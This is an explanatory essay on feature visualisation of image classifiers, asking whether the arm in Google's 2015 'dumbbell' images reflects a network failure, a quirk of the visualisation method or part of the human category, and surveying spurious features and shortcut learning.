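# Extra parts in feature visualisations: a failure of the network or part of the human category?

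## The dumbbell with an arm, and what is in dispute

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying trained neural networks. A program generates an image that strongly activates one chosen part of the network, and researchers look at the image to learn what that part responds to. They use it mostly on image classifiers, which sort photographs into categories such as "banana" or "school bus". The images are often easy to recognise, but sometimes they also contain things that are not part of the object. The best-known example comes from *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post published on Google's research blog on 18 June. Its four images for the category "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with human arms attached.

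Mordvintsev and Tyka were software engineers at Google, and Olah was an intern there. They wanted a way to check what a network had learned in training, so they started with random noise and gradually changed it towards what the network classified as, say, a banana. The images became readable only when the three also required them to share some statistics with natural photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

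The method half worked for dumbbells. "There are dumbbells in there alright," they wrote, but no picture seemed complete without a muscular weightlifter. They concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell". In a single sentence beginning with "Maybe", they suggested that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They did not report checking the training photographs. They drew the practical lesson that visualisation can help engineers correct such "training mishaps".

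The standard behind the verdict appears a few lines earlier, in an example about forks. They wrote that engineers show a network many examples in the hope that it will extract the essence of the matter and ignore the rest. A fork needs a handle and two to four tines, while its shape, size, colour and orientation do not matter. On this view, a synthesised fork lets the engineer see whether the network has correctly separated the essence from the variation.

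The arm fits awkwardly into that scheme. It is something that often appears next to a dumbbell in photographs, not a component like a fork's tines or a property that varies between examples, like a fork's shape, size or colour. The fork example doesn't cover things that appear nearby, such as a hand around the handle or a plate underneath. Mordvintsev and colleagues evidently counted the arm among the things to ignore, but they gave no list for dumbbells like the one for forks, presumably because the answer seemed obvious.

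They also did not report that the network made mistakes with real photographs. Their only evidence of failure was the synthetic images, and the network may have recognised dumbbells perfectly well with or without arms. Later retellings obscured this. Spratt (2018), in *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks*, an art historian's essay on machine vision, described the network as "inaccurately making the classification". She also stated as fact what had been a guess, that the training pictures showed numerous weightlifters and the network therefore treated the arm as essential. A commentator in The Conversation had already written in 2015 of "the dumbbell requiring an arm", a stronger claim than four images can support.

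### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns one number for each category it covers. Engineers train it on labelled photographs, often millions, adjusting its internal parameters (weights) until its answers match the labels. Much of the research on feature visualisation relies on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has a thousand classes. A table in *SpurLens* (2025), a paper on misleading visual cues, lists "dumbbell" as class 543, counting from zero.

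ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, so each class has a written definition that people judging the classes can read. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked online workers whether what activated a neuron was part of an object, a separate object or background, and gave them the definition, links to Wikipedia and three sample photographs. A classifier in training gets only photographs and class labels, so it can learn about dumbbells only from the pictures under that label and how they differ from the pictures under the other 999 labels.

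Mordvintsev and colleagues described the dumbbell network only as "one neural net we designed" and did not say what dataset it was trained on. ImageNet is a fair guess, because it has a dumbbell class and their title alludes to Inception, a Google network design that competed in ImageNet's 2014 contest.

Networks of this type consist of layers, typically ten to thirty in 2015, and each layer computes its values from those of the previous layer. A unit is whatever part of the network a researcher chooses to visualise. It may be a single neuron, a channel (one detector applied at every position in the image) or the output for a class (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017, *Feature Visualization*). For the dumbbell images, the unit was a class output.

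The number that the network computes for a class, before a last step turns all such numbers into probabilities, is the class score, or logit. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score of class *k* for an image *x* as

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here the φ values are the outputs of the second-to-last layer, each *w* is the weight of one of those outputs for class *k*, and *b* is a constant. Nothing in this sum separates features of the object from features of its surroundings. If one of the φ values rises whenever a forearm is in the picture, and its weight for "dumbbell" is positive, then forearms raise the dumbbell score, other things being equal.

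Feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and changes an image's pixels step by step to raise the output of the chosen unit, usually under constraints (regularisers) that keep the image readable. The resulting image is the unit's preferred image, and anything in it that is not part of the target object, such as the arm on the dumbbell, is an extra part.

### Two kinds of artifact

Many people would call the arm an artifact. The word has two meanings in this literature, and they lead to opposite conclusions about the network.

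An artifact can be a product of the visualisation method. Olah and colleagues use the word this way for the fine, noise-like patterns that fill a preferred image when the optimisation is unconstrained. The network responds strongly to these patterns even though nothing like them seems to occur in ordinary photographs. They also sometimes generated several images for one unit, adding a term that pushed the images to differ. They found that this term could make unrelated things appear, such as eyes. The remedy for such artifacts is a better visualisation method, and the network itself may be working correctly.

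An artifact can also be something that the network did learn, from an accidental regularity in its training data. Neuhaus and colleagues call this a spurious feature, meaning one that appears alongside the class object in the photographs and that the classifier learns as a feature of the class. In their main example, a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15%. Four classifiers that they tested labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". A preferred image with a feeder in it would accurately show what those networks had learned. The boundary of the category is less clear than this example suggests, and Neuhaus and colleagues admit that a proper definition of spurious features "is difficult".

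The dumbbell's arm could be an artifact of the visualisation method, in which case the image misrepresents the network, or an artifact of training, in which case the image represents the network correctly and the problem is what the network learnt. If the arm comes wholly from the visualisation, it isn't evidence of bad training.

Psychologists who study concepts use "artifact" in another sense, for anything that people make for a purpose. Museums use it this way too, and in the essay that retells the dumbbell story, Spratt also calls a set of parchment leaves from Egypt an artifact. "Made object" is a less confusing name for such things, and a dumbbell is one regardless of how we interpret the arm.

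### Three readings of the arm

Mordvintsev and colleagues took the arm as a sign that the network had failed to learn the category. On this failure reading, the network learned the arm along with the dumbbell because arms happened to appear in the photographs, and better-chosen photographs would have prevented the mistake.

Another view, the category reading, is that the arm is part of the human category. Dumbbells are made to be lifted by hand, so what people know and use when they classify things as dumbbells (their category concept) may well include the hand that lifts them. On this reading, the network picked up something that people would recognise as part of their own concept.

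Another possibility, the method reading, is that the image reflects the method more than the network. The optimisation, the constraints on it, or the researchers' decisions about which procedures to keep could have added the arm or greatly exaggerated its importance in the network's response to real photographs.

The 2015 verdict is about a network, but the evidence for it is a picture that an optimisation program made. Inferring the verdict from the picture requires two premises, and Mordvintsev and colleagues argued for neither. The first is that the picture is faithful, meaning that the arm corresponds to something the network learnt about dumbbells. The second is that the arm lies outside the category, since otherwise learning it would not be a failure.

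Faithfulness has some general support. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) took five classes whose preferred images did not look like standard examples: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. They moved the standard-looking photographs from each into a new class and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The new classes yielded standard-looking preferred images, and the leftover classes yielded odd ones much like those from before. The images therefore reflected the training photographs, as faithful images should. But the experiment used a different method from the one that produced the dumbbells, and a result about how typical a whole image looks does not show where one particular arm came from.

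One reason for doubt is that readable images owe something to the constraints used to produce them as well as to the network. Bornstein (2016) reported in Nautilus that when the computer scientist Jason Yosinski removed the requirement that a preferred image resemble natural pictures, the program still found an image that the network labelled with maximum confidence, but to a human eye it was pure static. Crook (2021), in *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, wrote that researchers keep adjusting their procedures until the images make sense to people, and argued that the results are better for exploring a network than for testing a claim about it.

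Researchers disagree about what even a faithful image represents. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) treats the preferred image of a class as a prototype, or typical example. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) compares such images with superstimuli, the exaggerated dummies that provoke an animal more strongly than the real thing does. The second comparison fits the procedure better, because the optimisation pushes the score very high whether or not the resulting image is typical. An image with a very high score is a poor guide to what the network needs. If arms raise the dumbbell score, an optimiser will tend to add them, but the same network may still score a bare dumbbell on a gym floor well above every other class. The images can show at most that an arm helps, so they don't support the joke that no picture is complete without a weightlifter, which treats the arm as a requirement.

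The premise about the category is different, because no measurement on the network is evidence for or against it. Mordvintsev and colleagues listed what belongs to a fork and what does not, but they left readers to do the same for dumbbells. Most readers will think of a bar and two weights, as a shop would describe the product. That list may be right, but it is a claim about a human category, and people could be wrong about which features they use to sort things. Using the word "essence" also commits a writer to the view that a definite set of features makes something a dumbbell. Spratt points to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who from the 1970s developed a rival account in which membership is a matter of degree and a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. If dumbbells are like that, there may be no clean essence for a network to distil.

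The two premises are independent. Someone who rejects faithfulness can agree that arms don't belong in the category and still find no failure, because they don't take the image as evidence of what the network learnt. Someone who thinks arms do belong can accept the image as a perfect record of the network. Evidence for one premise also doesn't support the other. If erasing the arm from photographs lowered the dumbbell score, that would show that the network uses arms, but not whether it should. Asking people what a dumbbell is might settle what the category includes, but it wouldn't show what the network learnt.

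## How a feature visualisation is made, and how an extra part gets into it

A search program produces a preferred image by making hundreds or thousands of small changes to a picture. It has no description of a dumbbell and no stock of objects to add, so an arm can get into the image only through the network's response, the constraints researchers put on the search, or the starting picture.

### The search, step by step

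Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the technique, write the task as

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl[a(x) - R(x)\bigr]$$

Here *x* is an image, given as a list of pixel values, and *a(x)* is the activation of the chosen unit when the network processes that image. *R(x)* is a penalty (the regulariser), which is large for the kinds of image that researchers want to avoid. "Arg max" means the image for which activation minus penalty is largest, and this is the preferred image, *x\**. Many papers write the penalty as λ*R(x)*, where the number λ sets its weight. Nguyen and colleagues credit the basic idea to a 2009 report by Erhan, Bengio and others.

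Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, believed they were the first to apply this method to classifiers trained on ImageNet. They used the class score as *a(x)* and the sum of the squared pixel values as the penalty, and in effect started from the average of all the training photographs. Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization*, started from random noise, as most researchers now do.

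A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. For each of them the program calculates how much the activation would rise if that number rose slightly. The full list of answers is the gradient, and the program moves the whole image a small step along it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \varepsilon_2\,\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

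The image after *t* steps is *x<sub>t</sub>*. The first fraction is the gradient of the activation, and the second is the gradient of the penalty. ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of the step in each direction. Engineers use nearly the same calculation to train a network, but they change the weights instead of the image.

This explains how an arm could form even though nothing in the program refers to arms. Suppose a faint diagonal smear appears beside the handle, and the "dumbbell" score rises a little because the smear slightly resembles a forearm. The next gradient step will tend to make the smear more like a forearm, and after a few hundred steps the image may include an elbow.

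The program stops when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a set number of steps. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps and noted that the search kept improving very slowly when run far longer. A preferred image is therefore usually not the image with the highest possible activation. The search can also settle on an image that no small change improves, even though a very different image would produce a higher activation.

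### Why the plain search produces noise

Without a penalty, the search usually produces noise-like patterns. Nguyen and colleagues show one that CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labels as a bell pepper.

This happens partly because, close to any given image, the class score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues used this approximation to find which pixels matter most in a photograph. When the sum has 150,528 terms, tiny changes that each raise the score add up to a large gain, and neighbouring pixels don't have to change together. The most efficient way to raise the score is therefore with a high-frequency pattern, one whose brightness jumps back and forth every few pixels.

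Olah and colleagues suspect that the design of the networks makes this worse. Many layers skip positions or merge neighbouring values, and these operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They say they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

### What each remedy adds or suppresses

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the noise, and each also affects other parts of the picture. The simplest is the penalty on squared pixel values. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) reports that it gives mostly grey pictures with a few edges and patches of colour at strategic places. A detail has to raise the activation by more than it adds to the penalty, so details that raise it only slightly tend to disappear, whether they belong to the object or to the surroundings.

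Other penalties directly target high frequencies. One penalises the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and a related method blurs the image slightly at every step. Both also remove real detail, such as sharp edges, so they should favour large, smooth shapes. A frequency penalty could therefore suppress the cross-hatched metal grip of a dumbbell, which is part of the object, while leaving the smooth forearm that appears with it untouched.

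A different approach is to move the image before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it randomly by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. A pattern that works only when every pixel is exactly in place loses its effect, while a wheel, an eye or an arm still works after a small turn. The procedure suppresses noise, but it does not distinguish recognisable things that belong to the object from those that don't.

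Olah and colleagues also changed how the program represents the image. The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). Their program adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, scaled so that broad, low-frequency waves change faster than fine, high-frequency ones. The fine waves can still build up if the gradient consistently increases them.

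This Fourier parameterisation leaves the highest-scoring images unchanged but alters the path the search takes, so it can change which of the many local optima the search reaches, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also notes. If one local optimum contains an arm and another does not, the choice of coordinates could determine which one a reader sees. The recipe is still used, for example with standard settings in *Probing the Probes* (2025).

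It works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made images for all thousand ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, a more recent network design, and measured how strong the waves were at each frequency. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Images made with two older designs did not have this excess.

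Their remedy was to fix the magnitude of every wave at its average over natural photographs and let the program adjust only the phases:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here φ stands for the phases, *r* for the fixed magnitudes, and F⁻¹ for the step that turns waves back into an image. τ is a random alteration, and E is the average over these alterations. The formula has no penalty, and therefore no λ. Fel and colleagues chose to vary the phases because experiments on human vision indicate that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

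An average magnitude contains no picture of an arm, so the constraint cannot supply one directly. But it also fixes the total contrast of the image, so the program cannot leave the background blank. The random alterations also favour a filled background. Fel and colleagues added noise and cropped the image at random, to about a quarter of its area on average, so a high score requires evidence for the class in most parts of the canvas. They acknowledge that such images often contain repeated or unimportant elements, and they add a mask that fades out the areas the gradient affected least.

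They also measured how much making the images readable lowers the class score. For one transformer, the score was 5.12 with the full procedure and 11.7 after they removed the mask, the crops and the noise. By both of their measures, the higher-scoring images were less like real photographs. The constraint seems to help people. In a test with 174 participants, those who had looked at the constrained images were better at predicting which of two partly covered photographs would excite a unit more. Images made by the 2017 recipe gave no significant advantage over no images. But Fel and colleagues caution that showing the spurious features a network has learned may require images outside the natural spectrum. Their constraint could therefore hide some extra parts as well as encourage others.

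### Priors learnt from photographs

The strongest remedy is to let a second network do the drawing. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, the program no longer adjusts pixels. It adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers, which an image generator turns into a picture. The generator had learnt to rebuild ImageNet photographs from such codes. If *G(h)* is the picture that the generator makes from code *h*, the task becomes

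$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\,\bigl[a(G(h)) - R(h)\bigr]$$

The results are much more realistic because the search can reach only pictures that the generator can draw. But a generator trained on photographs also learns what usually appears together in them. If it has mostly drawn dumbbells with hands, a small change towards "dumbbell" could add a hand even if hands don't affect the classifier's score. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a given feature comes from the prior, the network or both.

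One experiment suggests that the network can override what the generator has learnt. When a classifier was trained on photographs with the colour channels swapped, its preferred images also had swapped colours, although the generator had learnt from ordinary photographs. This is reassuring about colour, but it doesn't test whether a generator adds extra parts that don't increase the classifier's response.

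Newer work often uses diffusion models, the kind of generator behind many current image tools. *DEXTER* (2025) uses one to produce images that strongly activate features in a classifier's second-to-last layer. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside a diffusion model, and starts the search from an image that the model generated with the feature's influence turned up. Anything in that starting image may remain in the final one simply because the search never removed it.

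Montavon and colleagues explain the trade-off in terms of probability. If the program maximises log *p*(class | *x*) alone, where *p*(class | *x*) is the probability the network gives the class for image *x*, it finds the image that most convinces the classifier. If it maximises

$$\log p(\text{class}\mid x) + \log p(x)$$

where *p(x)* measures how common an image like *x* is, then by Bayes' rule it finds the most likely image of that class. A prior that is too weak allows images far from any photograph. One that fits its own data too closely takes over the search, which then mostly maximises the prior and can hide the classifier's faults. For checking a model, they say, a slightly weak prior, such as one that merely favours natural colours, can be enough.

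Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimise an image so that its activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs of the class, instead of maximising an activation. They recognise that this would bring in backgrounds, such as the grass that may regularly accompany animals that excite a unit for facial features. So for units inside the network, they weight each activation by its relevance to the unit under study. Their images for "pineapple" still point to units that respond to groups of fruit, which they attribute to the many training photographs of several fruits together.

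### Several images for one unit

One image can mislead by showing only one of the things that excite a unit. Olah and colleagues therefore generated several at once and added a diversity term to the objective:

$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

For each image *a*, the matrix *G<sub>a</sub>* records which channels of a layer tend to be active in the same places, which roughly describes the image's textures and style. (*G<sub>a</sub>* is unrelated to the generator *G* above.) "Vec" writes the matrix out as one long list. The fraction measures how similar two images are, and the minus sign means the program scores higher when they are more different.

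In one case, the single preferred image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves. Real photographs supported the broader interpretation that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. The same approach could show whether an arm is necessary to activate a unit, but Olah and colleagues found that the diversity term can itself add unrelated objects.

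Running the search again from new noise is a weaker check. Nguyen and colleagues report that the results often resemble one another, so four similar dumbbells with arms are not four independent pieces of evidence.

### Class score or class probability

For a class, the program can maximise either the class score or the probability that the network computes from all the scores. Writing *S<sub>c</sub>* for the score of class *c*, the probability is

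$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k}\exp S_k}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Simonyan and colleagues chose the score, because the program can raise the probability just by pushing the other scores down. When they tried the probability, the images were less clear. Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from the score, but suggest that the probability may simply be harder to optimise. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the logarithm of the probability, which fits the probabilistic account and has worked well in practice.

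The choice affects what appears in the image. Maximising the score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike and nothing in the objective penalises features they share. The network may even assign the image to a class other than the one it was made for. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50, a widely used classifier, put only 21% of its own Fourier-style images and 29% of its magnitude-constrained ones in the intended class. Fel and colleagues had reported that other networks recognised between 82% and 97% of the constrained images made for a related network. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, so these figures may depend heavily on the settings.

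The probabilities *P<sub>c</sub>* depend only on the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. Training adjusts the network to give the right probabilities, so the network learns to use evidence that favours one class over the others, without having to learn all of the object's parts.

### An accurate classifier that prefers an arm

An invented example shows how this puts an arm in the picture. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is a dumbbell image. A bar with weights is visible in 95% of dumbbell images and in 0.01% of the others. An arm is visible in 60% of dumbbell images and in 20% of the others. Within each group, the two cues are independent, so the presence of an arm doesn't change the chance that a bar with weights is visible.

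By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is a dumbbell image are the starting odds, 1 to 999, multiplied by a ratio for each cue. Seeing the bar and weights multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.0001, or 9,500. Seeing an arm multiplies them by 0.60/0.20, or 3, and seeing no arm multiplies them by 0.40/0.80, or one half. The results for the four possible images are as follows.

| Visible in the image | Probability of "dumbbell" | Log-odds |
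|---|---|---|
| Bar and weights, with an arm | about 97% | 3.4 |
| Bar and weights, no arm | about 83% | 1.6 |
| An arm only | about 0.015% | −8.8 |
| Neither | about 0.0025% | −10.6 |

These are the correct probabilities given the two cues. A classifier that produced them would recognise a dumbbell lying alone on the floor and reject an arm without a dumbbell, but the image it scores highest would still include an arm.

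The last column is the natural logarithm of the odds, and it has the same form as the class score in a real network's last layer, a constant plus a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = -10.6 + 12.2\,b + 1.8\,m$$

Here *b* is 1 if the bar and weights are visible and 0 if they are not, and *m* is the same for the arm. The weight for the arm is positive whenever arms are more common in dumbbell images than in other images. A program that maximises the score will include the arm whether its weight is 1.8 or 0.01, so the picture shows the sign of the weight but not its size. If a penalty subtracts more than 1.8 from the score for drawing an arm, the best image leaves it out.

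The preferred image can include an arm even when the network has been shown dumbbells without one, so the 2015 guess that it never had been is unnecessary. In the example, 40% of the dumbbell images have no arm. Adding more of these would remove the arm from the preferred image only once the share of dumbbell images with an arm fell to 20%, the same as in other images.

The preferred image depends as much on the other classes as on the dumbbell images. Suppose the dumbbell images stay the same, but the only other class is "barbell", and people's arms are visible in 60% of barbell images too. The arm's ratio is then 1 whether it is present or absent, so its weight is zero. A dumbbell's bar and weights would also do little to distinguish the two classes, because a barbell has them too, and the classifier would have to rely on something like the length of the bar. If arms were visible in 80%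 of barbell images, an arm would count against "dumbbell" and the preferred image would leave it out.

A learnt prior can add an arm even when the classifier doesn't favour one. Suppose the only classes are dumbbells and barbells, and arms appear in 60% of the images of each. An arm is then no evidence for either class, but the most likely dumbbell image still has one, which comes entirely from *p(x)*. The prior can also leave out an arm that the classifier favours. If arms appeared in 40% of dumbbell images and 20% of a large and varied set of others, an arm would be evidence for "dumbbell", but the most likely dumbbell image would have none.

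### Where the example stops

In real networks, the cues for the dumbbell and the arm are not separate. A hand hides part of the grip, so the two are not independent, and a network can respond to the combination. Some hidden units seem to respond to combinations. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes units that respond only to dogs on leashes, and one that responds to trees in front of sky and ground. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit for television screens that also detects the people on them.

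*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) traces how a classifier recognised a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. One contributing unit responded to animals on branches and took input from units for colourful feathers and units for wood. Similarly, a network might have a unit for a hand around a bar but no separate unit for the bar. A preferred image for "dumbbell" may then include the hand, because the program has no other way to get the bar's contribution. Achtibat and colleagues also warn that a unit can be strongly active without the network relying on it for its prediction.

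A companion can also matter far more than the arm does in the example. Nguyen and colleagues took a network that writes captions for pictures and searched for images that would make it produce "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images they got showed branches but no birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still included one. The invented classifier would never make that mistake with an arm, so an extra part in a preferred image can come from a network that uses context well or from one that context misleads.

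The example also limits the program to four possible images, each of which could be a photograph. A real search isn't limited to such images. It can draw a second arm and a third, or an arm more muscular than any in the training data, and the score may keep rising, even though the network learnt what counts as evidence only from photographs. The bell pepper images in the survey often show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues wonder whether the network had learnt only local details such as shiny green skin, but they also point out that a program that changes pixels separately can add another piece more easily than it can compose a whole pepper. The number and size of the arms in a preferred image are therefore poor measures of how much the network depends on arms.

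## The case that the network failed to learn the category

A network can favour arms slightly without ever making a mistake because of it, so anyone who thinks the 2015 network failed has to explain what is wrong with favouring arms at all. They argue that the word "dumbbell" refers to a kind of object, which is still a dumbbell on a rack, in a delivery box or at the bottom of a lake. A classifier that has learnt the category should recognise it in all these places. If its dumbbell score also rises for arms, it is partly responding to something other than dumbbells. Sooner or later an image will contain a dumbbell without an arm, or an arm without a dumbbell, and the bare dumbbell will score too low or the arm holding something else will score too high.

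On this view, an arm in the preferred image is a useful warning, because it can reveal the fault before the network fails on a real photograph. Engineers normally test a network on photographs much like the ones it trained on. Arms and dumbbells still appear together in those, so the fault may not lower the network's accuracy at all. Mordvintsev and colleagues had this use in mind when they wrote about correcting training mishaps.

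### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a family of such faults in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ from them systematically. The rule the engineers intended works on both.

Their simplest example is a small network they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learnt to classify them by location instead of appearance.

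Labelled photographs allow shortcuts because a label applies to the whole picture and doesn't mark which part is the object. If cows mostly stand on grass, a rule that detects grass will get most of the cow labels right. Training a network to reduce the usual measure of error also does little to make it learn more features once a simple one predicts the labels. In the star and moon pictures, counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network cannot infer from such data which rule the engineers wanted. Collecting more photographs doesn't solve this if the cows in them also stand on grass.

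By this definition, relying on a feature is a shortcut only if it leads to failure somewhere. Neuhaus and colleagues draw a similar line. Let *C<sub>k</sub>* be the set of images that contain an object of class *k*, and *S* the set of images that contain some feature, such as a bird feeder. They call the feature correlated with the class when it often appears with the object but can also appear without it, so that both of these sets have members:

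$$C_k \cap S \neq \varnothing \qquad\text{and}\qquad S \setminus C_k \neq \varnothing$$

Such a feature is spurious once the classifier has learnt it, and harmful if it is enough to make the classifier name the class when the object is absent. Neuhaus and colleagues accept that a spurious feature can be harmless, because people also use context to become more confident in a decision. For the invented classifier that gave a lone arm almost no chance of being a dumbbell, the arm was a harmless spurious feature.

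### The horse classifier and the source tag

Researchers often use the name "Clever Hans" for a model that gets the right answers from the wrong cues. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was actually reading his questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, equates Clever Hans behaviour in machine learning with relying on a shortcut.

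The best-known case in image recognition also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier that is not a deep neural network. The other was a deep network pretrained on other data. Both were very accurate on horses.

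To find out why, they used a method that divides a classifier's score among the image's pixels. For some horse photographs, the Fisher vector model's score came mainly from the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" answer, and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

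The deep network did not make this mistake. Its score came mostly from the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag made almost no difference. But it did treat padding at the edges of photographs as evidence for "aeroplane". The network accepts only square images, so the team had to pad the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the problem when they inspected the pixel maps by eye, and found it only with a program that grouped similar maps together.

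Nobody would defend the tag or the padding as part of the category, but the rider is a harder case. A rider is no more part of a horse than an arm is part of a dumbbell, yet Lapuschkin and colleagues did not object to the rider and contrasted the deep network favourably with the model that "cheated". Their experiments prove that classifiers can learn things that merely accompany an object, but they don't provide a rule for treating the arm as a fault and the rider as acceptable.

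### Changing the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks depend on an object's surroundings. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dog, insect and fish, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds, taken either from another photograph of the same class or from a photograph of a randomly chosen class. Cutting and pasting leaves flaws in both sets of pictures, so the difference in accuracy between them is a fair measure of the background's influence.

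The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine broad classes. Preliminary tests did not support the idea that a thousand narrower classes force a network to rely more on the object, or the idea that the larger number of photographs helps.

Xiao and colleagues searched for the background that would most mislead the network about each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. They also trained networks on pictures with the objects removed, and these networks still classified 40 to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

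The 87.5% figure applies only to backgrounds chosen to cause errors. On random backgrounds, ResNet50 trained on ImageNet still classified 76% of the pictures correctly, down from 82% on matching backgrounds. A background also includes everything around the object, so these experiments can't show how much one accompanying item, such as an arm, contributes.

### Photographs of the companion alone

Neuhaus and colleagues isolated single companions using feature visualisation. An ordinary network would have produced noise, so they chose one trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes in its input, since such networks produce more meaningful images. They split each class score into components, each capturing one way the training photographs of that class vary. They then generated a preferred image for each component, starting from plain grey.

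For every class, a researcher looked at the ten components whose preferred images the network assigned to that class most confidently. Each image appeared beside the five training photographs that activated the component most. The inspection took about 13 hours for all thousand classes. A second person then checked the results, which left 322 components from 233 classes classified as spurious, about 3% of those inspected.

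The researchers then searched for real photographs that contained the companion without the object. This search turned up the empty bird feeders that four classifiers labelled "hummingbird". Some of the photographs showed bees on a feeder, and the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees. Two classes can also share a companion. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often in the fireboat training photographs, so a jet can lead a classifier to label a fountain as a fireboat.

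This is strong evidence that a preferred image can give the kind of warning that the failure reading depends on. The hummingbird image showed a feeder and no bird, which is a strong sign that the feeder alone may trigger the answer. But Google's images all contained dumbbells as well as arms, so they leave open whether an arm alone would have had any such effect.

### Newer models

The networks in these experiments are old by the standards of the field, but Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues found the same problem in a larger model with more varied training (*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, 2024, since revised). They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in the same numerical space, after further training on ImageNet.

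Their method uses that shared space. They set the weights for each class to CLIP's representation of the class name, then trained them on ImageNet photographs and checked which other words the trained weights were close to. For "fire truck", one was "firemen". They then used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures for each of several descriptions, checked the pictures by hand, and ran the classifier on them. The results for three objects are below.

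| Object | What they added | Correct without it | Correct with it | Wrong class induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | "Fire truck", 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | "Crossword", 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | "American lobster", 37.2% |

Păduraru and colleagues picked these cases to demonstrate harm, so the figures are not averages. Extra people in a picture might also make any bird harder to recognise, but that wouldn't explain why 93% of the answers were "fire truck". Networks unrelated to CLIP made similar mistakes on the same pictures, and ResNet50 recognised the peafowl among firemen only 30% of the time. Păduraru and colleagues therefore suspect that the connection comes mainly from ImageNet, where firefighters often appear with their trucks.

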